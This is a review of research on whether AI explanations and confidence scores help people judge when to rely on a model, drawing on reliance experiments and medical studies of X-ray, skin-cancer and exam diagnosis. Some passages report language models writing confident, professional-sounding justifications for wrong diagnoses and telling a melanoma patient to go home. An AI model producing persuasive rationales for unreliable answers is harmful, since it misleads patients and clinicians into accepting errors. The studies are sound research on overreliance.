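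A valid path proves that the exit is reachable, but if the path is invalid, the exit may still be reachable by another one. How much a path proves also depends on the question. If the model has to say which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit helps very little, because the user would need the shortest path to each. Similarly, a highlighted sentence in a trusted article can be enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show whether the review is positive overall.

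Faithfulness is less important for judging when to rely on an output than for checking what a model has learned. A path drawn by a separate program would prove that the maze has a way out, even if the model had reached its answer differently. The arithmetic behind the ward patient's score of 4 is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't show whether the patient will need intensive care. An explanation can therefore serve one of these two aims and be useless for the other.

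Guo, Ustun and Hullman consider the verification theory too narrow. A warning that the model is unreliable for a certain kind of patient may prompt a doctor to examine such a patient more closely, even though it doesn't verify anything about that patient. Their objection seems right for predictions about the future, which nobody can verify when they are made.

Even when users can check an answer, they may not bother. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Suppose a right answer is worth 20 minutes of a user's time, the model is right 80% of the time, and the user can always solve the problem alone in 10 minutes. Accepting the advice without checking is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 minutes, which is more than the 20 − 10 = 10 minutes from solving the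 problem alone.

A nine-minute check of the explanation is worth only 20 − 9 − 2 = 9 minutes, so the user does better to accept the advice unchecked. The two minutes subtracted are the average time added by solving the problem when the check reveals an error. A one-minute check is worth 17, which makes checking the best choice. Higher stakes also favour checking. If a right answer is worth 60 minutes, a five-minute check is worth 53, compared with 48 for accepting the advice unchecked and 50 for working alone.

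Many explanations may fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task without them. For example, estimating the calories in each ingredient of a meal is about as hard as estimating the total, so a list of ingredients saves the user little work. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance more when the task was harder or the explanation was easier to check, and their maze experiments supported this.

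The theory also implies that users of an accurate model have little reason to look for its rare errors. If the model is right 98% of the time, accepting its advice is worth 19.6 minutes, while a one-minute check is worth only 18.8. Explanations that only seem easy to check are another problem, because users may glance at a heat map for a second and feel that they have verified the output.

### Confidence scores and prediction sets

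A confidence score can help a user decide when to rely on an output, even without giving reasons. In the calibration table, a user could accept the 50 outputs with 98% confidence and decide the other 50 cases alone. If the user is right 80% of the time when working alone, this approach would be expected to score 49 + 40 = 89, compared with 80 for either the user or the model alone. The benefit shrinks if the user struggles with the same cases as the model. It disappears if the user gets no more than 31 of the other 50 cases right, which is how many the model gets right.

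A prediction set lists every answer that remains reasonably likely, instead of only the most likely one. Conformal prediction makes such sets and guarantees that they contain the true answer at least as often as a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. For a model that diagnoses patients, the developer takes 99 past cases that the model did not train on. For each case, a program calculates 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis. It sorts the results from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as a threshold. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis for which 1 minus its probability is at or below the threshold.

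If the threshold is 0.75, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 25%. A patient with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 10% for a blood clot gets a set with two diagnoses. If the probabilities are 90%, 7% and 3%, the set contains only pneumonia.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but only on average over all patients. Suppose half the sets in a yes-or-no task contain both answers. Those sets are always right but useless, so the sets with one answer need to be right only 80% of the time for the overall rate to reach 90%. The new patients must also come from the same population as the past cases, so the guarantee would no longer hold if the hospital moved its old portable scanner to an outpatient clinic.

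An explanation could warn the clinic's staff that the estimates depend on the serial number. It could also help a user combine the output with information that the model lacks. Suppose a nurse gets an alert for a patient over 75 and sees that the oxygen sensor has slipped off the patient's finger. A counterfactual explanation shows that there would be no alert if the oxygen reading were normal, so the nurse knows to put the sensor back on and measure again. A confidence score based on the faulty reading wouldn't show that the alert depends on that reading. When a prediction set contains two diagnoses, an explanation of the evidence for each could help the doctor choose the next test.

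A fair test of an explanation should compare it with a confidence score or a prediction set. If the comparison group sees only the model's answer, the explanation may appear to help because it conveys uncertainty, which a single number could have done more simply.

### The uncertainty of an explanation

Explanations can be uncertain too. Brankovic and colleagues recommend measuring how much they vary by resampling the data and recalculating the feature scores, or by retraining the model from several random starting points. Suppose that across 20 retrained versions of a ward model, the score for oxygen stays between 2.3 and 2.7, while the score for age ranges from −0.5 to 3.5. Training consistently gives oxygen about the same importance, but the importance of age depends on which version the hospital installs. The installed version may still use age in a definite way, so the range does not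 measure the error in that version's explanation.

Brankovic and colleagues also suggest comparing several explanation methods and combining their results to reduce disagreement. Combining results can mislead when the methods measure different quantities. For example, averaging oxygen's Shapley value of 2.5 and its gradient of 3 in the original ward formula gives 2.75, which measures neither.

An explanation can also be stable without being faithful to the model. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely depend on what a network has learned, so they would change little between training runs, and a misleading explanation could look very certain.

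A screen that shows "95% confidence" beside an explanation needs to show whether the figure refers to the feature scores or to the prediction. According to Brankovic and colleagues, knowing the confidence of an explanation increases clinicians' trust, but that trust would be misplaced in clinicians who mistook the figure for the chance that the prediction is right.

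## What experiments found about explanations and reliance

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early direct test of whether a confidence score or an explanation helps people decide when to follow a model. In the first of two experiments, 72 online workers judged whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Beside each fact, they saw how many in ten people with that characteristic earned more than $50,000.

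After 20 practice cases, each participant worked through 40 cases, answering each one alone and then choosing between their own answer and the model's. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents. Participants learned the correct answer after every case. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of 10 the model was right on similar people.

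Without the confidence score, participants switched to the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the score, they switched much more often when it was above 80%, even if they didn't see the model's answer before handing a case over to it. The score made reliance better calibrated but didn't make the final answers more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time alone, compared with 75% for the model. They also found the model's difficult cases difficult, so keeping their own answer when the model was unsure didn't improve accuracy.

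The second experiment replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of Shapley values for the eight facts. Participants switched about equally often at every level of confidence, as they had with no extra information. They could in principle have worked out the confidence from the chart, because the bars for and against a high income nearly cancel when the model is unsure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants instead checked whether the longest bars made sense. Marital status, for example, is a sensible reason to predict a high income, but it can have the longest bar whether or not the model is confident.

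The group that saw explanations and the comparison groups had only nine people each. The confidence score had a larger effect than explanations in this experiment, but with so few people it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from them.

### When the model is better than the user

Some researchers had earlier reported that explanations helped. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. On their own they were right about 51% of the time, while the model was right 87% of the time. Explanations improved their accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues point out that people became more willing to accept the model's advice whether it was right or wrong. Accepting another 10% of such a model's advice adds 7.4 percentage points to accuracy, by Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, even if the user can't tell good advice from bad.

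Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight earlier results of this kind, and in every one the model alone did better than people using it. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, for example, online workers estimated house prices using models that showed their most important features. The workers' average error was $331,000 alone and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model's own was $200,000. Zhang and colleagues cite this study among several suggesting that too much information about a model can make people's decisions worse.

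Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence score. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions. Some explanations came from the model and others from human experts.

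On every task, people working with the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score. They often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so the net change was small. The persuasive explanation in the earlier 100-case example follows the same pattern.

In a pilot with 150 people, Bansal and colleagues highlighted either only the words that supported the model's answer or the words that supported each of the two possible answers. People overrelied on the model less when they saw evidence for both answers, but results were better overall when they saw evidence only for the model's answer. The main study also tested an adaptive version that showed the opposing evidence only when the model was unsure, but it had no significant advantage over the other explanations.

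### How people use explanations

Many people may not read explanations closely enough to find errors. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 participants who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants gave an answer, saw the advice of a model that was right in 11 cases, and answered again. They were not told the actual outcomes. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw each feature's importance shown through highlighting, a bar chart or text.

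In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed the instruction. This probably overstates how inattentive people are when it matters, because the instruction was in the easiest case and the model agreed with everyone's first answer. Participants generally spent about half as long on the advice when it agreed with them, so they may save their attention for disagreements.

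When participants disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, which is only slightly better than switching indiscriminately. Text and bar chart explanations made people more likely to switch than no explanation did. Highlighting made no significant difference, although it showed the same kind of information. Among people with no experience of AI, text explanations led to a switch in 77% of disagreements when the model was right and 73% when it was wrong. Participants' final answers were right 72.3% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted all the advice. Spillner and colleagues had planned to study something else and describe their analysis as exploratory.

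An explanation might also affect reliance by shaping people's impression of the model. In an experiment reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw SHAP explanations with the model's advice. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the model was right only half the time, and they didn't tell participants whether their judgments were correct.

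People who felt they understood the model's reasoning also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome. People who held either view were more likely to abandon a correct answer for the model's wrong advice. But among people with similar views of the model's competence and responsibility, those who felt they understood it followed wrong advice less often. Feeling that they understand a model may therefore help people question it and also make them more willing to defer to it.

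These links are between behaviour and attitudes measured by questionnaire, which the researchers didn't assign at random. They did randomly assign the explanations, but these had correlations of only 0.11 with switching to wrong advice and 0.04 with switching to right advice. The experiment is better evidence about who follows wrong advice than about how much harm explanations do.

### The average effect on accuracy

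Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. All of the studies measured how often people chose the correct answer in classification tasks. Combining their results makes small effects easier to detect.

Haag used a standardised effect size, Hedges' g, because the tasks differed in difficulty. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

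| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, compared with no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations, compared with advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The effect of 0.52 includes the benefit of the model's advice, which people would get without any explanation. The effect of 0.09 is what the explanation adds. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be less than one extra correct answer in 100. Even 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was larger in studies with weaker methods, such as unclear random assignment or excluding many participants from the analysis. In the studies at low risk of bias, the effect was not significantly different from zero.

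The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations.

Haag measured accuracy, not how well people calibrated their reliance on the model. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations did nothing, or that they helped when the model was right and did equal harm when it was wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Some comparison groups also saw confidence scores, so Haag was partly testing whether explanations add anything to a score. Haag also excluded studies that gave explanations only after a task, to prepare people for the next one, so the result provides little evidence about whether explanations help people learn.

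### When people and models do better together

A person and a model have synergy if they do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, measured synergy in 106 experiments from 74 papers. On average, the combinations did worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better (an effect of −0.23), but substantially better than people alone (0.64).

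Two experiments in the collection used the same design but had opposite results:

| Task | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The model helped people in both tasks, but only the bird task showed synergy. The whole collection had the same pattern, with an average synergy of 0.46 when people were better than the model and −0.54 when the model was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to trust their own judgement.

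Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to synergy, and they conclude that researchers may want to pay less attention to both. The evidence for that advice is weaker than it looks, because the experiments they compared also differed in their tasks, models and participants. Zhang and colleagues found that a confidence score clearly changed how participants relied on the model, even though it didn't improve their accuracy.

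### Learning from outcome feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues' average may also depend on how little chance participants had to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included outcome feedback. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. A model that is right 80% of the time would make about six errors in 30 cases, and without feedback participants would not find out which cases those were.

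Feedback could make explanations more useful by helping people learn which ones tend to accompany errors, as in the earlier example of alerts based mainly on age. Berger and colleagues therefore compared synergy in experiments with and without feedback. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true average under the statistical model.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
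|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experimental conditions with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly negative synergy, based on 148 results. With feedback, the estimate was positive, but it was based on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues estimated the difference between the two at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Among results without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference.

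This comparison is correlational because none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Experiments with feedback may have had higher synergy for other reasons. Bansal and colleagues' paper, for example, is one of the ten with feedback, but its experiments also used models about as accurate as people, which leaves more room for synergy, and they found synergy without explanations too. Berger and colleagues added each factor that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered to the analysis, and the direction of the results stayed the same. That makes it less likely that any one of those factors explains the difference, but a factor that nobody recorded still could.

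Feedback isn't always enough either. Zhang and colleagues gave feedback after every case, but their nine participants with explanations still relied on the model about equally however confident it was. Berger and colleagues also found, in three datasets that recorded each decision in order, that people learned to follow a more accurate model only when the task gave them informative signals. A convincing test would randomly assign both explanations and feedback, run long enough to include many errors, and measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately in the later cases.

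### Whether participants could have known better

Another criticism is that in many experiments, researchers blame participants for mistakes they had no way to avoid. Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, and a participant loses 1 point for carrying an umbrella. If the penalty for getting wet is 5 points, leaving the umbrella at home loses 1.5 points on average, so it is better to take it. If the penalty is only 2 points, the average loss is 0.6, so it is better to leave it. A participant who doesn't know the penalty can't work out the right choice, and a dry day wouldn't show that taking the umbrella was a mistake.

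In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if a perfectly rational person with the same information could have identified the best decision. Participants need to know the possible answers, how the researchers will score their decisions, and enough about how the information relates to the outcomes to estimate how likely each outcome is. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions with AI. Only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only seven scored the decisions by the same rule they used to pay participants.

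Their example is a hypothetical study in which people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. Participants know that the model is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. They also see a confidence score but aren't told exactly what it measures. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the chance of a delay from this information. If participants with explanations follow more wrong advice, the researchers might conclude that explanations cause overreliance, but they would have no standard for judging how much reliance is too much.

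Comparisons between randomly assigned groups remain valid. If people with explanations accept more wrong advice than people without them, the explanations caused the difference in that experiment. Hullman and colleagues object to the further claim that the participants reasoned badly. With enough information, researchers could also find out where participants went wrong. A participant might start with a false idea of how common delays are, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or understand the chances but choose badly. An explanation can't correct all of these mistakes, so designers learn little from an experiment that doesn't tell them apart.

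### The case against explanations for calibrating trust

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that showing users explanations added to complex models after training is the wrong approach altogether. They cite experiments in which explanations made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, and others in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones. They also argue that a faithful explanation of a complex model is too complicated for users to understand, while a simple one misdescribes the model.

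Afroogh and colleagues want experts to test and certify a model's outputs instead. They compare this with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors prescribe because trials showed it works, although researchers still don't fully understand how.

The experiments support the claim that explanations, as researchers have usually tested them, don't reliably calibrate trust, but they don't show that explanations can't. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that most experiments tested explanations under conditions where people couldn't learn what an explanation reveals about errors. Hullman and colleagues' criticism also applies, because many participants lacked the information they needed to know when to trust the model. These points weaken the case against explanations without providing evidence that explanations work.

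Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments are more direct evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations did so across five studies with 731 participants, but only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. The dilemma about faithfulness matters less here, because users can check a path through a maze for themselves. They can't do the same for predictions about the future, such as whether a student will drop out. For those tasks, the proposal to test models thoroughly looks stronger, and giving each user feedback on outcomes would be a small-scale version of that testing.

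### Making people think first

If people accept advice too readily, a designer can use *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick judgements and prompts people to reason more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version in which users see the case and make their own prediction before they see the model's.

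Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one in which people decided before seeing the advice. Spillner and colleagues report that these designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation with the advice did, but that participants liked them less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* also states that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

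Deciding first also takes at least as long as working without the model. That might be worthwhile for a rare, serious decision, but hardly for hundreds of routine ones. A hospital could require deciding first only when the model's confidence is low, although this would miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

More recent evidence is mixed on whether the benefit carries over to other tasks. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog*, 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the model's recommendations. The designs were especially ineffective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to accept advice without checking it.

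In several experiments, people relied on models poorly even though they decided on their own answer first. Spillner and colleagues' participants all recorded an answer before seeing the model's advice. When they were right and the model disagreed, they still followed its advice a third of the time. Participants who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it, and each doubling of that time lowered the odds of switching by 18%. This could protect people from bad advice, but it could also make them cling to their own mistakes. When the model was right and participants disagreed, they rejected its advice about half the time.

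Some designs try to prompt thought without making the user solve the whole case. Tim Miller's proposed approach, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Bansal and colleagues' two-sided highlighting was similar but still came with a recommendation, so it didn't fully test the idea. Other designs show part of the solution and leave the user to finish it. In an experiment summarised in *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. Apparently, having more of the work to check helped people more than doing some of it themselves.

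## Medicine

In medicine, the people who want to check what causes a model's outputs are usually different from those who want to judge how confident to be in one output. Developers and hospitals can compare outputs for thousands of patients to find out whether the model tracks disease. A doctor has one patient and one output, and someone who photographs a mole at home has even less information. Both may have to wait a long time to learn the correct answer. If a model classifies a skin cancer as harmless, the person may not discover the error until the cancer has spread.

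A model from the University of Michigan shows the difference between checking causes and judging confidence. It diagnoses the causes of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021) notes that the model focused on pacemakers when it diagnosed heart failure. A pacemaker is a reasonable clue to heart disease, but the model might do badly on patients with heart failure who don't have one, or overestimate the risk of heart failure in patients who do when other data point to a different diagnosis. Developers can test for both problems by comparing the model's performance on patients with and without pacemakers. A doctor who sees a pacemaker highlighted on a heat map learns that this patient's estimate may be too high, but not by how much.

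### Heat maps that showed the false cue

Members of the same team later tested whether clinicians can use such a clue. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were right.

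Participants diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's estimates. The estimates came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six patients and, for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to also see heat maps and 231 to see none.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant details such as low bone density. The experiment tested both aims at once, because the heat map showed the false cue, and a clinician who recognised it would have known not to rely on the estimate.

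Without help, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the models changed that, in percentage points.

| Model | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard | Heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased | None | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased models, and the interval for that figure runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have done nothing, or they may have undone more than half of the harm. They didn't undo all of it, since participants who saw them were still much less accurate than they had been alone.

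A clinician who notices colour over the bones must also see that the bones are thin, connect thin bones with old age, and realise that the model may be using age in place of signs of infection. Even then, the estimate may look sensible, because pneumonia is more common in old people. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Each participant also saw only three biased outputs, which is very few for spotting a pattern.

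The result matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. These clinicians could review heat maps, but the maps did little to protect against the model's errors.

Another safeguard is to withhold a model's low-confidence outputs. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this reduced the harm from people's readiness to accept automated advice but increased false negatives (missed cases of disease). Withholding outputs would also do little about a model that has high confidence for a bad reason, such as one that predicts pneumonia with high confidence for every 80-year-old.

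### Written explanations of chest X-rays

A written explanation can name what it refers to, so it might convey a reason better than a heat map's coloured patch. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in a study of 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant checked a model's findings on 80 X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The model was right 70% of the time in every condition, but participants believed they were using four different models.

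The program that wrote the explanations had learned from radiologists' reports. It chose a finding first and then wrote text to match it, so a wrong finding got the same kind of professional-sounding justification as a right one.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the model was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They still liked the text best and the heat maps least, and on average they thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text.

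Kayser and colleagues had asked three radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was medically correct. The ratings didn't measure faithfulness or whether the model's finding was right. In one case, the model wrongly reported bleeding in the lungs, but its explanations got high ratings. When wrong findings came with the more correct explanations, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the finding if they saw a text explanation than if they saw none. They apparently took an accurate description of the X-ray as a reason to believe the diagnosis, though it only supports the description itself.

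Explanations of wrong findings usually contained much less correct information than explanations of right ones, so they could reveal an error. When good explanations came with right findings and poor ones with wrong findings, participants who saw both text and a heat map were 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heat map alone. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the finding, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. A doctor can't know in advance whether they match. Reading both explanations also raised the average time per X-ray from 36 seconds to 43.

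### Lay people judging moles

People without medical training have little knowledge to check an explanation against. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 of them whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from a model that was right on ten of them. One group saw the model's answer with a confidence score. The others got a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

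On average, the model's help raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table breaks the change down, in percentage points.

| Assistance | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI news article, Xu puts the two effects of the language-model explanations at about 13% and 21%.

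The kinds of assistance that helped more when the model was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as would happen if they persuaded users to accept the model's answer. The similar images could hardly work otherwise, because they all had the diagnosis that the model had given. Users could not see if, for example, half the nearest matches were harmless, which might have made them suspicious.

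Language-model explanations still gave the highest average accuracy, because the model was usually right. If the effects stayed the same for a less accurate model, these explanations would beat a plain answer with a confidence score as long as the model was right more than about 58% of the time. But the differences in overall accuracy between the four kinds of assistance were not statistically significant, while the extra loss of accuracy from language-model explanations when the model was wrong was significant. The average also counts all errors equally, although missing a melanoma is far more serious than mistaking a harmless mole for one. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

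The written explanations could not have revealed a false cue, because an image classifier made the diagnosis and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote a justification for it. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so an untrained reader would have had no reason to object. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, and that newer models might have different effects.

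Someone who asks a chatbot directly may get worse advice than these participants did. For *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (October 2026), the dermatologist Lynch gave 200 skin lesions to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the most capable language models then available. Choosing among six diagnoses, one model was right on 84 lesions and the other on 85. An image classifier with a design from 2015 was right on 125. Both language models mistook a melanoma on an ear for a harmless growth and said the patient could go home. All 200 lesions had worried somebody enough to order a biopsy, so they were probably harder to diagnose than most of the moles people photograph.

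*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning about a model's limits makes lay users more careful. In the study, 418 people in the UK each rated 15 outputs from a skin cancer model. Each output came with a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score, which showed how similar the picture was to the model's training images. One group learned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the output.

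Compared with a minimal introduction, the warning changed how closely people's ratings of single outputs matched the model's actual performance, but only on some performance measures. It did not reliably change their trust in the system as a whole. It also made no difference whether an introduction used examples of confident or unconfident outputs.

Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because participants got no outcome feedback. The study measured ratings rather than decisions, and participants barely distinguished between trusting an output, finding it trustworthy and expecting it to be accurate. The study shows that a short warning is a weak remedy, but it doesn't show whether the warning would have stopped anyone from following bad advice.

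### Physicians' accuracy and confidence

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a short list of options. Working alone, the physicians gave the right disease as their first answer only 11.5% of the time. The model was correct about 79% of the time, and its help raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points.

The plain answer with a confidence score helped most, adding 25.8 points, and the language-model explanation helped least, adding 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only a prediction. But the difference between the plain answer and the explanation was not statistically significant in the preprint, so it is safer to conclude that explanations had no clear benefit over the plain answer.

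When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whatever kind of assistance they had. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, because a physician can check an explanation against existing knowledge while a lay person uses it to form an opinion. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The physicians named about one disease in nine correctly, so they had few right answers to abandon. A physician who replaces a wrong answer with the model's wrong answer has followed bad advice, but accuracy stays the same.

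Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students. A larger share of students than physicians were right only on cases where the model was right, a pattern the researchers call deference. This comparison is fairer because both groups did the same task. But a student who doesn't know a disease will also be wrong whenever the model is, even without deferring to it.

With language-model explanations, the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model. Even when the model was wrong, the correlation was higher than without it, while the other kinds of assistance lowered it. Language-model explanations added least to physicians' accuracy but seem to have helped them most in judging whether they were right, which could help a doctor decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist. Among lay people, these explanations weakened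 the link between confidence and accuracy when the model was wrong.

Physicians were less independent when they saw the model's answer before making their own diagnosis. With language-model explanations, the share of physicians who were right only when the model was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the answer first than if they diagnosed first. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy for either physicians or lay people.

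### Misleading explanations for medical students

Da Teng and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test what happens when an explanation is wrong. Solan (2026) summarises the trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, in *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*. The participants were 111 medical students who had finished their basic courses but had not yet started their main hospital training. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with no explanation, a correct one or a misleading one. The misleading explanations often started from accurate premises and drew a false conclusion.

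| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that were the one the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Correct and misleading explanations raised confidence by almost the same amount. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but students given misleading explanations showed no such difference.

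The students' low scores limit what the trial can show about good explanations. Guessing on five-option questions would give 20%, so these questions were probably too hard for students at this stage. Correct explanations also helped surprisingly little, though more advanced students might have made better use of them. The harm from misleading explanations is clearer, because students who saw them moved towards a particular wrong answer. But every misleading explanation was completely wrong, so the harm was probably greater than ordinary, partly correct explanations would cause.

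### Trials with specialists

The best result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a study of 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

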